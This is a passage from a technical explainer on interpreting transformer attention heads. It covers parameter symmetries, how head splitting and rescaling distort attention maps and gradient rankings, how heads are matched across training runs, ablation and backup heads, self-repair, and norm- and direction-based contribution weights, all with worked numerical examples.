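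Splitting head 1 equally gives two heads that each add (0.7, 0). The output is still (1.4, 1.4), but the average over the three maps is now about (0.467, 0.333, 0.2). Tokens a and b were tied before the split, and now a has more weight. With nine copies of head 1, the average would be (0.56, 0.24, 0.2), and splitting head 2 instead would give b more weight. The head-averaged map depends on how many heads a layer uses for the same computation, even when that number doesn't affect any prediction.

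The shares can be negative or greater than 1. With α = 3, one copy adds (4.2, 0) and the other adds (−2.8, 0), so two apparently powerful heads mostly cancel. With α = 0, one copy adds nothing, so we could give it any query and key matrices, and therefore a completely different attention map, without changing the output.

Designers fix the number of heads before training, so no ordinary model gains heads in this way. But training can produce heads with similar maps, and averaging then counts their shared pattern several times. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared the maps of heads within each layer of GPT-style models and found that they were most similar in the early and late layers.

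### When are there no other symmetries?

A parameter-space symmetry is a change to a model's parameters that leaves its function the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries for many kinds of network. Besides the relabelling of heads, an attention layer has symmetries inside each head. The attention scores depend on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If we multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the transpose of M's inverse, the product stays the same, and so does the layer's function. In the same way, we can multiply the value matrix by an invertible matrix N and the output matrix by the inverse of N.

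These freedoms are large. In BERT-base, M and N are 64 by 64 matrices with 4,096 entries each, so the 12 heads of a layer have 98,304 such entries, or one for every 24 weights in the layer's attention matrices. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) derives a general ratio of 1/(2H) for a standard layer with H heads. With a single full-sized head, half of the parameters would be redundant in this sense.

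*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* proves that, under certain conditions, relabelling and these changes inside heads are the only symmetries. If two layers with the same number of heads give the same output for every input of every length, then some reordering pairs their heads so that each pair differs only by an M and an N. The theorem requires three things:

- The query, key and value vectors are no longer than the token vectors.
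- Each head's query–key product and value–output product have the highest rank that the head's size allows.
- No two heads in the same layer have the same query–key product.

The proof uses the independence result from the same paper, that heads with different query–key products can't cancel one another on all inputs. Subtracting one layer from the other gives a combined layer whose output is always zero. If a head's query–key product appeared nowhere else in the combined layer, the head's value–output product would have to be zero, which the rank condition forbids. So each head has a partner in the other layer with the same query–key product, and their value–output products must also be equal for the difference to be zero. Two full-rank factorizations of the same matrix can differ only by an invertible matrix, which gives M and N.

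Head splitting is consistent with the theorem because it creates two heads with the same query–key product. Tran and colleagues state a version that concludes, rather than assumes, that the number of heads is equal. They add that the conditions fail only for a negligible set of parameter values. A trained layer may still come close to failing them, for example if two heads have almost the same query–key product. Quite different parameter values for those two heads could then produce nearly the same outputs.

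The theorem also applies only to layers without biases, the constant vectors that BERT and GPT-2 add to queries, keys and values. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores for a given query equally, which doesn't change the softmax output, so Kozyra and Bronstein list changes to the key bias as a further symmetry. Changing the value bias also has no effect if the layer's output bias changes to compensate, because each head's weights sum to 1.

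The theorem also does not describe whole models, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across layers. There is at least one more symmetry in the many models that rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. Li and Shen show that in such a model one can rotate the residual stream and multiply it by a constant, if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it changes to match. The maps stay the same, but the projected values all rotate together and their lengths change by the same factor.

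### Which measurements survive a rewriting?

If rewriting a model changes a quantity but not the model's function, that quantity can't be a property of the function. The table shows how such rewrites affect several common measurements. "Renumbered" means the values are the same but belong to different head numbers. The last column assumes that both copies keep the original value matrix and split the output matrix between them.

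| Measurement | Relabel heads | Scale queries up and keys down | Scale values up and output matrix down | Split a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Renumbered | Same | Same | One map appears twice |
| Head-averaged map | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Norms of raw values | Renumbered | Same | Change | Same, but appear twice |
| Norms of projected values | Renumbered | Same | Same | Each copy has its share |
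| Gradients with respect to parameters | Renumbered | Query and key gradients change | Value and output gradients change | Change, except for the output matrix |
| Effect on the layer output of removing a head | Renumbered | Same | Same | Each copy has its share |

The norms of raw value vectors don't reliably rank tokens, even within one head. Suppose two tokens have raw values (1, 0) and (0, 2), with norms 1 and 2. Multiplying the first coordinate of every value by 10 and dividing the matching row of the output matrix by 10 changes the norms to 10 and 2. This reverses their order, but the head still adds the same vectors. Projected values avoid this problem because they include the output matrix. However, their norms depend on how constants are split between the value and output biases, so it is safer to leave out the value bias when measuring them.

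Parameter gradients are less reliable than they look. Developers often use them to decide which heads matter and which to remove. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied a head's query matrix by a constant c and divided its key matrix by c. The attention scores stay the same, but the query gradient is divided by c and the key gradient is multiplied by c. If the original gradients have squared norms a for the keys and b for the queries, the head's combined gradient norm is √(ac² + b/c²). This has a minimum but no maximum, so one can raise it as far as one likes for any head. Kim proves that, by choosing a constant for each head, one can produce any ranking of the heads by this norm without changing any prediction, as long as none of the gradients is zero.

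In practice, rewriting the heads can greatly change which ones have the largest gradients. Kim ran 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, comparing the three heads with the largest gradients before and after rewriting. In the median test, only one of the three was the same. When Kim ranked the heads by the effect of removing them, the top three were the same in every test.

In the most extreme case, Kim used gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from an ELECTRA model that classified film reviews. The choices before and after rewriting the model differed in four heads. Accuracy was 50.92%, close to guessing, after removing the heads chosen from the original model, and 94.84% after removing those chosen from the rewritten one. So there is no special reason to trust the ranking that the original trained parameters give.

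Kim chose the scaling factors, and milder ones have less effect. In 324 tests on one model, the average overlap in the top three heads was 79% for mild rescaling and 51% for aggressive rescaling. Eight public models already had slight imbalances between their query and key matrices or their value and output matrices, which factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would correct. In Kim's tests, balancing the matrices before computing gradients always gave the same choice of heads, as did multiplying each gradient norm by the norm of its parameters. Neither method guarantees a good choice, and Kim notes that removing the heads chosen after balancing can still hurt accuracy.

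None of this affects gradients with respect to the input, such as those Jain and Wallace compared with attention, because these gradients depend only on the function the model computes. Rescaling inside a head also leaves gradients with respect to the attention weights unchanged, because it changes neither the weights nor the projected values.

### Rotary positions and shared keys and values

Most current language models have fewer of these symmetries than BERT does. Rotary position encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product of a query and a key, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. That rotation sits between W_Q and W_K in the product, so a change to the queries cancels against the inverse change to the keys only if it commutes with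 every such rotation.

Tran and colleagues prove that the only changes left are to rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 64-dimensional keys, that leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for rotations that make a model easier to compress, but it ignores the remaining query–key rotations because there are too few of them to help. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds the exception that pairs rotating at the same speed can also be mixed with one another.

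Rotary positions don't restrict the value and output matrices or the order of the heads. They also don't prevent the rescaling in Kim's tests, since multiplying a vector by a constant commutes with rotating it.

Grouped-query attention also restricts the order of heads. To save memory, the heads in a group share one key matrix and one value matrix, but each has its own query and output matrices. Heads can swap places within a group, and whole groups of the same size can swap places, but one head can't move to another group by itself because it would then use different keys and values. With 32 heads in eight groups of four, the number of allowed orders falls from about 2.6 × 10^35 to about 4.4 × 10^15. Any rescaling of the shared keys or values must also be the same for every head in the group, so Kim's result about arbitrary rankings applies to groups and not to the individual heads in them.

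### Matching heads between training runs

With even 10^15 possible orders, head numbers don't correspond across separate training runs. If one run produced the running example and another produced the same layer with its heads relabelled, comparing head 1 with head 1 would give a JSD of about 0.10, even though the two layers compute the same function. Two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model are easier to compare because their heads started out the same.

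Theus and colleagues match heads by their weights. They first find a rotation that brings the two models' residual streams into line, because separate runs may store the same information in different directions. For every head i in model A and head j in model B, they then compute a cost:

C_ij = ‖QK_i − QK_j‖² + ‖OV_i − OV_j‖²

QK is a head's query–key product, OV is its value–output product, and the double bars mean that the squared differences are summed over all entries. Using these products instead of the separate matrices makes the sum independent of the arbitrary M and N inside each head. Finally, the researchers choose the one-to-one pairing of heads with the lowest total squared difference, a standard problem that a computer can solve without trying every order.

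Tran and colleagues tested a similar method on six-layer models with four heads per layer. They retrained only the first attention layer from different starting points, matched the heads, and averaged the two versions' weights. If the heads correspond, the averaged model should work about as well as the originals. The order their method chose ranked, on average, between 2nd and 5th of the 24 possible orders.

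Averaging the weights successfully also required aligning the matrices inside each matched pair of heads. With the right order alone, the averaged model's excess loss was 62% to 91% of what it was with no matching. Adding the alignment reduced it to roughly 7% to 11%.

Matching heads is harder when every layer comes from a separate run. Tran and colleagues tried many head orders, but found that averaging such models still raised the loss substantially on large datasets. Li and Shen report almost no increase for language models with 160 million parameters. They matched the heads by weight, then trained the other transformations, including the rotation of the residual stream, to lower the averaged model's loss, so their success is only indirect evidence that they paired the heads correctly.

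To transfer fine-tuning from one model to another, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, match whole heads before rearranging the coordinates inside them. They compare heads by the singular values of their query, key and value matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Earlier methods treated all the heads as one large matrix and could combine parts of different heads, an error Rinaldi and colleagues call head contamination. Singular values don't depend on the order of the coordinates, but they change under the rescaling that Kim used. They also don't depend on which directions a matrix stretches, so two heads with quite different functions could look alike.

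One can also match heads by their attention maps on real text. Bali and colleagues ran 100 prompts through separately trained models and compared the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of the other model. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth.

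The 0.70 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because attention weights are never negative and even very different maps overlap. The two maps in the running example have a cosine similarity of 0.64. Comparing maps alone also misses what the heads do with the tokens they attend to. After a map swap, every map has a perfect match in the original model, so this method would report complete agreement even though the two layers' outputs are (1.4, 1.4) and (0.6, 0.6). Weight-based matching would detect the difference because it compares the query–key and value–output products together.

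Heads from separate training runs sometimes have no correct one-to-one match. The symmetry theorem guarantees a match only between layers that compute exactly the same function, and separate runs don't produce such layers. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with outputs from a prompt that had a different answer, and looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to that answer more than 90% of the time. In one run, with 99% accuracy on the task, replacing the output of a single head was enough. In another, with 97% accuracy, the smallest set they found had five heads.

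## How does redundancy among heads mislead a test?

Removing one head from a multi-head model often leaves the prediction unchanged, even when that head helped to produce it. The other heads may supply enough information to give the same answer, or later parts of the model may make up for the loss. An experimenter who removes heads one at a time can conclude that none of them matters, although together they determine the answer.

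Researchers call heads redundant in several situations. Two heads may have similar attention maps, but removing one can still change the prediction, because the heads can take different information from the same tokens. Two heads may write similar information to the residual stream, even if their maps differ, and removing either one may then leave the prediction unchanged. Or a head may contribute little until another head fails, then supply what is missing. The ordinary attention map of such a backup head may not show that it can do this.

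### Removing one head or several

Suppose the model in the running example answers yes if the two coordinates of the layer's output sum to more than 1, and no otherwise. Head 1 adds (1.4, 0) and head 2 adds (0, 1.4), so the sum is 2.8. The table shows the model's answers with some heads missing, for thresholds of 1 and 2.

| Heads present | Sum | Answer with a threshold of 1 | Answer with a threshold of 2 |
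|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.8 | yes | yes |
| Head 1 only | 1.4 | yes | no |
| Head 2 only | 1.4 | yes | no |
| Neither | 0 | no | no |

With a threshold of 1, removing either head alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both flips it. Either head is enough, even though head 1 gives most of its weight to a and head 2 to b. Kadem and Zheng point out that scoring components separately assumes independence, meaning that removing one has the same effect whether or not another is present. That assumption fails here because removing one head changes the answer only when the other is also gone.

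If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, single ablation gives each head a score of 0. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants, gives each head one half. It starts with no heads, adds them back in every possible order, and averages the change each head makes when it is added. Whichever head is added first changes the answer from no to yes and scores 1, and the other scores 0.

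Single ablation tests whether the prediction would change if only this head were missing, and here it wouldn't. The Shapley value divides the heads' joint effect between them, so the values always add up to that effect, which is 1 in this case, while the single-ablation scores add up to 0. But a Shapley value of one half doesn't predict the result of any experiment, because no removal changes this answer by half.

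With a threshold of 2, both heads are necessary. Removing either one flips the answer, so single ablation gives each head a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the joint effect. The Shapley values are still one half each, so they can't distinguish this case from a threshold of 1, where either head is enough. The full set of outcomes can distinguish them, because adding the outcomes with both heads and with neither, then subtracting the outcomes with each head alone, gives −1 for a threshold of 1 and +1 for a threshold of 2.

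Heads also depend on each other when they work in sequence. *Beyond Parallelism* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2025) gives an example in which one head moves information from token u to token v, and another moves it from v to the last token. Neither head alone can move anything from u to the last token, but the two in sequence deliver a quarter of the signal, because each passes on half. Induction heads depend in the same way on a head in a lower layer. Single ablation detects these heads well, since removing either breaks the chain. A test that keeps one head and removes the other would wrongly suggest that both are useless.

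Testing every combination of heads is practical only for a few heads. BERT-base has 144, which make 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10^43 combinations. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested all 31 combinations of five selected heads for several tasks in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B depended mainly on one head, while questions about digits in Llama-3-8B depended on a group of five. Quirke also tried to infer which heads mattered by removing random groups of them. This identified the dominant heads but not all of the five-head groups.

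### Pruning in 2019

The first large experiments on removing heads aimed partly to make models smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set heads' outputs to zero in two trained models. These were a large English–French translation transformer with 16 heads in each attention layer and a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned an English–Russian translation model with 48 encoder heads.

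| Study and model | Heads removed | Training during pruning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues, translation encoder | 1 of 96 at a time | None | Significant for 8 heads, and an improvement for 4 of those |
| Michel and colleagues, whole translation model | 20% of 288 | None | No noticeable loss, but a sharp drop beyond this |
| Michel and colleagues, BERT-base | 40% of 144 | None | No noticeable loss, but a sharp drop beyond this |
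| Voita and colleagues, news and web text | 38 of 48 | Encoder | 0.15 BLEU lost |
| Voita and colleagues, film subtitles | 44 of 48 | Encoder | 0.25 BLEU lost |

Michel and colleagues also found that most layers could work with only their best head if every other layer kept all of its heads. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, where keeping only one head lowered the model's BLEU score of 36 by 13.6 points.

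Many heads that could be removed individually without harm were still doing something that the model needed at least some heads to do. The effects of removing each of the translation encoder's 96 heads separately sum to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, but when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of those heads together, BLEU fell to around 30.

They decided which heads to remove first by measuring how strongly the loss responds to a small change in a number that multiplies each head's whole output. Unlike the parameter gradients in Kim's tests, this measure stays the same when one rescales the matrices inside a head. But it still scores each head separately, with all the others present. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) criticizes early pruning methods generally for evaluating heads in isolation, because they then can't account for overlap between heads.

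The share of heads that can be safely pruned also varies by task and model. In a blog post about the same work, *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, Michel (2020) puts it at up to 60% in some cases and concludes that multiple heads are generally better than one.

Voita and colleagues removed a much larger share of the heads because their model could adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, added a penalty for open gates, and continued training the encoder until most gates closed. As the number of heads fell, some remaining heads took on new functions. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. As with the earlier retraining tests, this doesn't show that the original model made no use of the removed heads.

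### Redundancy in larger language models

Recent work suggests that whether a head is redundant depends on what the researcher measures. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, set 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL to zero, without retraining. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved by 0.92, which is less surprising given that Chowdhury had chosen the heads using the same benchmark. But the number of known training passages that the model reproduced word for word fell by 91.5%, which shows that the heads had a function that average perplexity on this benchmark didn't detect.

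Some heads are easy to remove because they add little, so other heads may not need to compensate for their loss. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies heads in models such as Gemma-3-4B that put most of their attention on a sink at the start of the text, and argues that these heads explain part of the redundancy in large models.

The word "redundant" sometimes refers only to this inactive case. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, calls a head causally redundant if replacing its output barely changes the combined output of its layer. It calls a head information-redundant if adding image or text tokens barely changes the information the head contains. Neither definition requires another head to do the same job. By the first definition, neither head in the running example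 is redundant, because removing either one halves the sum from 2.8 to 1.4. But 1.4 is still above the threshold of 1, so the answer stays the same.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites further evidence that a head's effect depends on context and on the other heads. Heads that are unimportant on one dataset may therefore matter on another, although Michel and colleagues found that the effects of removing heads had a correlation of more than 0.5 across two datasets for the same task.

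### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured success by comparing the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

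Three heads, called name movers, in the tenth and eleventh of the model's 12 layers contribute most directly to the right answer. They attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then identified eight backup heads by looking for those with the largest direct effect on the logits after the removal.

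In the intact model, four of these eight heads already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the repeated name, and one followed the subjects of clauses. So in practice there is no clear line between writing similar information and acting as a backup. The attention maps would not have identified all eight heads, since some attended to the wrong name at least as much as the right one.

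Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest how the switch might work. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names too. Perhaps an early layer marks the task as pending, and the first head that can perform the task does so and removes the mark. If that head is missing, the mark remains and a later head performs the task. Rushing and Nanda call this account speculative, and they note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have such backups.

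A test that keeps a chosen set of heads and removes the rest can also miss backups. Wang and colleagues' full explanation, with 26 heads, reproduced 87% of the logit difference. A simpler set without the backups came even closer to the intact model, so a good match doesn't show that the list of relevant heads is complete. They therefore removed the same heads from both the chosen set and the whole model, and checked whether performance fell equally. It did for random choices and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when an algorithm searched for bad cases, it found removals that made the set and the model differ by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

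### How much of the lost effect returns

Measuring self-repair requires separating a component's direct effect from the total effect of removing it. The direct effect is how much the component's own output raises the logit of a chosen token, leaving out anything that later components do with it. The total effect is how much the logit changes when one removes the component and lets the rest of the model respond. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference:

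self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later components have made up for 60% of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate when a whole attention layer's output is replaced in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced a layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, then recorded how the direct effect of every later layer changed. For middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

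Two changes in later layers restored the lost effect. A later attention layer increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less once an attention layer had stopped raising it. The change in attention contributed more when the researchers removed an earlier layer. When they removed layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the repair came from feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

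Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text from the models' training data. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so the model predicted better without the head. The 70% from factual prompts therefore cannot be used as a constant to correct ablation scores.

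Part of the repair was a by-product of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If the removed head's direct effect falls to zero, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

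If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's effect, even though no other component behaves differently. On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, rescaling offset roughly 30% of that effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as only indicative, because such fractions are hard to measure reliably.

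Individual neurons in the feed-forward layers also account for some repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes the subtraction too, so the total falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of opposition is common in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose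 it more strongly, and when the output was removed, the next layer often moved in the direction of the missing output. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this opposition, so results from GPT-2 may not reveal how newer models respond to ablation.

These routes have different implications for an attention map. If another head supplies the missing information, the prediction had a second source. If a neuron stops subtracting or the scale changes, there may be no second source, and the head's effect was already partly cancelled or scaled down in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda still expect ablation to find the most important heads, because repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. A test is more likely to misclassify heads of middling importance.

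### What replaces the head's output

A researcher who removes a head has to put something in its place, and the choice can change the result. In the running example with a threshold of 2, suppose head 1 adds (1, 0) on an average text. Replacing its output with zero gives a sum of 1.4 and changes the answer to no, while replacing it with the average gives 2.4 and leaves the answer at yes. The yes answer on this text therefore requires some output from head 1, but not the 0.4 by which that output exceeds its average.

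Zero ablation tests whether the head's output matters at all. But later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and an output of zero may never occur in normal use. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. It also disturbs the final rescaling more than mean ablation or resampling does. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation reduced the scale on 100% of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, compared with 98.75% for mean ablation and 90.66% for resampling. For another head in the same model's last attention layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping.

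Mean ablation goes further than averaging only the attention map, because it also fixes the information the head takes from the tokens. The result depends on which texts go into the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. An average over their original sentences would still have carried the information that one name appears twice, which is part of what the model needs for the task.

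Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another text. That output is realistic by itself but may not fit with the other heads' outputs. A single substitute can mislead. If head 1 added (0.2, 0) on one text and (1.8, 0) on another, the test's answer would be no with the first and yes with the second. McGrath and colleagues therefore used outputs from 15 other prompts, and still saw large differences between them.

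Mean and resample ablation are usually more relevant than zero ablation to someone reading a heat map of one text, because the reader wants to know what the head did with that particular text. As the example shows, a head can have no measured effect under mean ablation and still have one under zero ablation.

### Restoring a head's output

After ablating a head, researchers often restore its original output. If the prediction recovers, they may conclude that the head carried a particular piece of information, such as which calculation to perform. Quirke tested that inference by moving the output into a different prompt.

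In one case, removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of correct answers to questions about clock times by 1.875, equivalent to cutting their probability to about 15% of its original value. Restoring the most important head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. A simple classifier could also extract information about the task from the heads' outputs.

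Quirke then took this head's output on a prompt that asked for addition and put it into a matching prompt that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. On its own, this would suggest that the head carries the instruction to add, but the rise was 1.338 in a control where the source prompt asked for the same calculation as the target. The output had carried broad information about its source prompt rather than addition specifically.

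In the fully controlled tests, which covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, no head carried a computation cleanly from one prompt to another. Quirke doesn't conclude that no such heads exist. The method did detect a known transferable signal when the target prompt left the task open, but that signal couldn't override an explicit instruction to do something else. The failed transfers are therefore weak evidence about what the heads lack. The successful repairs show that the model needed those heads' outputs on the original prompts, but not what the outputs represented. If a head's map highlights the word "plus", a successful repair doesn't establish that the head signals addition to the rest of the model.

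### What a null result says about an attention map

If replacing a head's output while leaving the other heads in place doesn't change the prediction, then for that input and that replacement, the prediction didn't require the head's usual output or whatever the head took from the tokens its attention map highlights. This refutes the claim that the model would have answered differently without that head.

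As with a token shuffle, an unchanged prediction doesn't show that a highlighted token was unimportant. In the running example, both heads take something from c. An unchanged prediction also doesn't show that every change to the map would leave the answer the same. Suppose the text had a fourth token with almost no weight and a projected value of (−3, 0) in head 1. With a threshold of 1, removing head 1 would still leave the answer at yes, but moving nearly all of the head's weight to the fourth token would bring the sum close to −1.6 and change the answer to no.

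A null result is also ambiguous, because the head may have done nothing or the model may have replaced it. Removing the likely substitutes at the same time helps separate these cases, as does measuring the head's direct effect in the intact model. When the model has a backup, McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the component that acted or to those that would have compensated. Faithfulness concerns what actually produced the prediction, which favours the component that acted.

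The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small gave 59% of their attention to the correct name on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). Their attention maps correctly showed which name they were copying into the prediction, even though removing all three heads reduced the model's preference for that name by only 5%.

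## What must be added to attention weights to say which token mattered?

Judging which token mattered within one layer requires the attention weight and at least the length and direction of the projected value vector it multiplies. Explaining a whole prediction also requires a rule for combining heads and layers. Researchers have proposed many such rules, which can rank the same tokens differently.

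### Adding length and direction

Kobayashi and colleagues add the length. They score a token by the length, or norm, of its projected value after multiplying it by the attention weight. For a layer with several heads, they first add up the vectors that all the heads take from the token, then measure the length of the total:

score of token j = ‖Σ_h α_ij^h × (projected value of j in head h)‖

In the running example, a and b each score 1.2. Token c supplies (0.2, 0) through head 1 and (0, 0.2) through head 2, so its total is (0.2, 0.2) and it scores 0.28. Because the vectors are added before their length is measured, contributions from different heads can cancel. If c had supplied (−0.2, 0) through head 2, it would have scored 0.

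Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT-base with 992 Wikipedia passages. The rank correlation between attention weights and projected-value norms was −0.69 for the [SEP] marker, −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. So weights overstate the contribution of markers and punctuation especially. Common words also had shorter projected values than rare ones, but a word's attention weight was hardly related to its frequency.

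In a German–English translation model, they used both scores to guess which source word matched each translated word. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% for norms and 29.8% for weights. This test compares the scores with alignments made by people, so it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

Norms ignore direction. Two tokens can supply long vectors that point opposite ways and cancel, and both will score highly. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone correct this by measuring how far each vector extends in the direction of the layer's output o_i. Writing v_j^h for the projected value of token j in head h, the contribution weight is

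c_ij^h = ⟨o_i, α_ij^h v_j^h⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = α_ij^h × (‖v_j^h‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j^h)

The angle brackets denote a dot product. The second form separates the score into the attention weight, the relative norm, and the alignment with the output. In the running example, the output is (1.4, 1.4), which has a length of about 1.98.

| Head | Token | Attention weight | Relative norm | Alignment | Contribution weight |
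|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 1 | b | 0.2 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 1 | c | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 2 | a | 0.2 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 2 | b | 0.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 2 | c | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Token b has a contribution weight of 0 in head 1, although its attention weight there is 0.2. The six contribution weights sum to 1 across both heads, so unlike attention weights they share a scale. The totals by token are 0.43 for a, 0.43 for b and 0.14 for c. Splitting a head in two wouldn't change these totals, though it would change the head-averaged attention map. A contribution weight can be negative if its vector points against the layer's output.

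Direction accounts for much of the difference between attention weights and contribution weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first. Multiplying attention weights by the relative norm raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the alignment instead raised it to 83%. These figures compare the two measures, but showing that contribution weights are more faithful requires an experiment on the model.

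*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero in every head but leaves the attention weights unchanged. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward part, and measures how much the direction of the updated token's vector changes. Each test sentence had one word that determined the right answer, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha [do/does] not disgust Anne". In BERT, raw attention weights identified these words less well than random scores did. Norms did much better, and value zeroing did best. However, because value zeroing measures only direction, it misses changes that affect only a vector's length. If we apply it to the attention output in the running example, removing c changes (1.4, 1.4) to (1.2, 1.2), which points the same way, so c scores zero.

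### Testing contribution weights by removing tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored each token by its average contribution to all later positions, ignoring the sign. They then set the projected values of some tokens to zero in every layer and recorded the change in perplexity. If the measure is good, perplexity should change a lot when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed (comprehensiveness) and only a little when the lowest-scoring tokens are zeroed (sufficiency).

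On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention weights, norm-weighted attention, and norm-weighted attention divided by the output's length, for every model and removal rate. The ranking was similar on educational web pages. With Llama-3.1-8B, removing tokens with low contribution weights also preserved accuracy on several question-answering benchmarks at higher removal rates than the alternatives. Adding direction improved the results more than adding length.

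The test suits contribution weights because it deletes exactly the vectors whose size and direction these weights describe. But it averages over all later positions, so it shows which tokens help the model predict a text in general, whereas a reader of a heat map usually wants to know about one prediction.

The main results also exclude attention sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not remove tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start-of-text marker's vector. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights damaged them gradually. They conclude that attention wrongly ranks sinks as the most important tokens. But a larger change means a better comprehensiveness score, so attention did better on this test, and the collapse shows that the models depended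 on the sinks. In the sufficiency test, Qwen3-8B deteriorated early because most measures ranked its several sinks as unimportant, so the sinks were removed.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that contribution weights rank ordinary tokens better than attention weights do. Whether they rank all tokens better, including attention sinks, depends on what purpose one thinks sinks serve.

### Are attention sinks passive?

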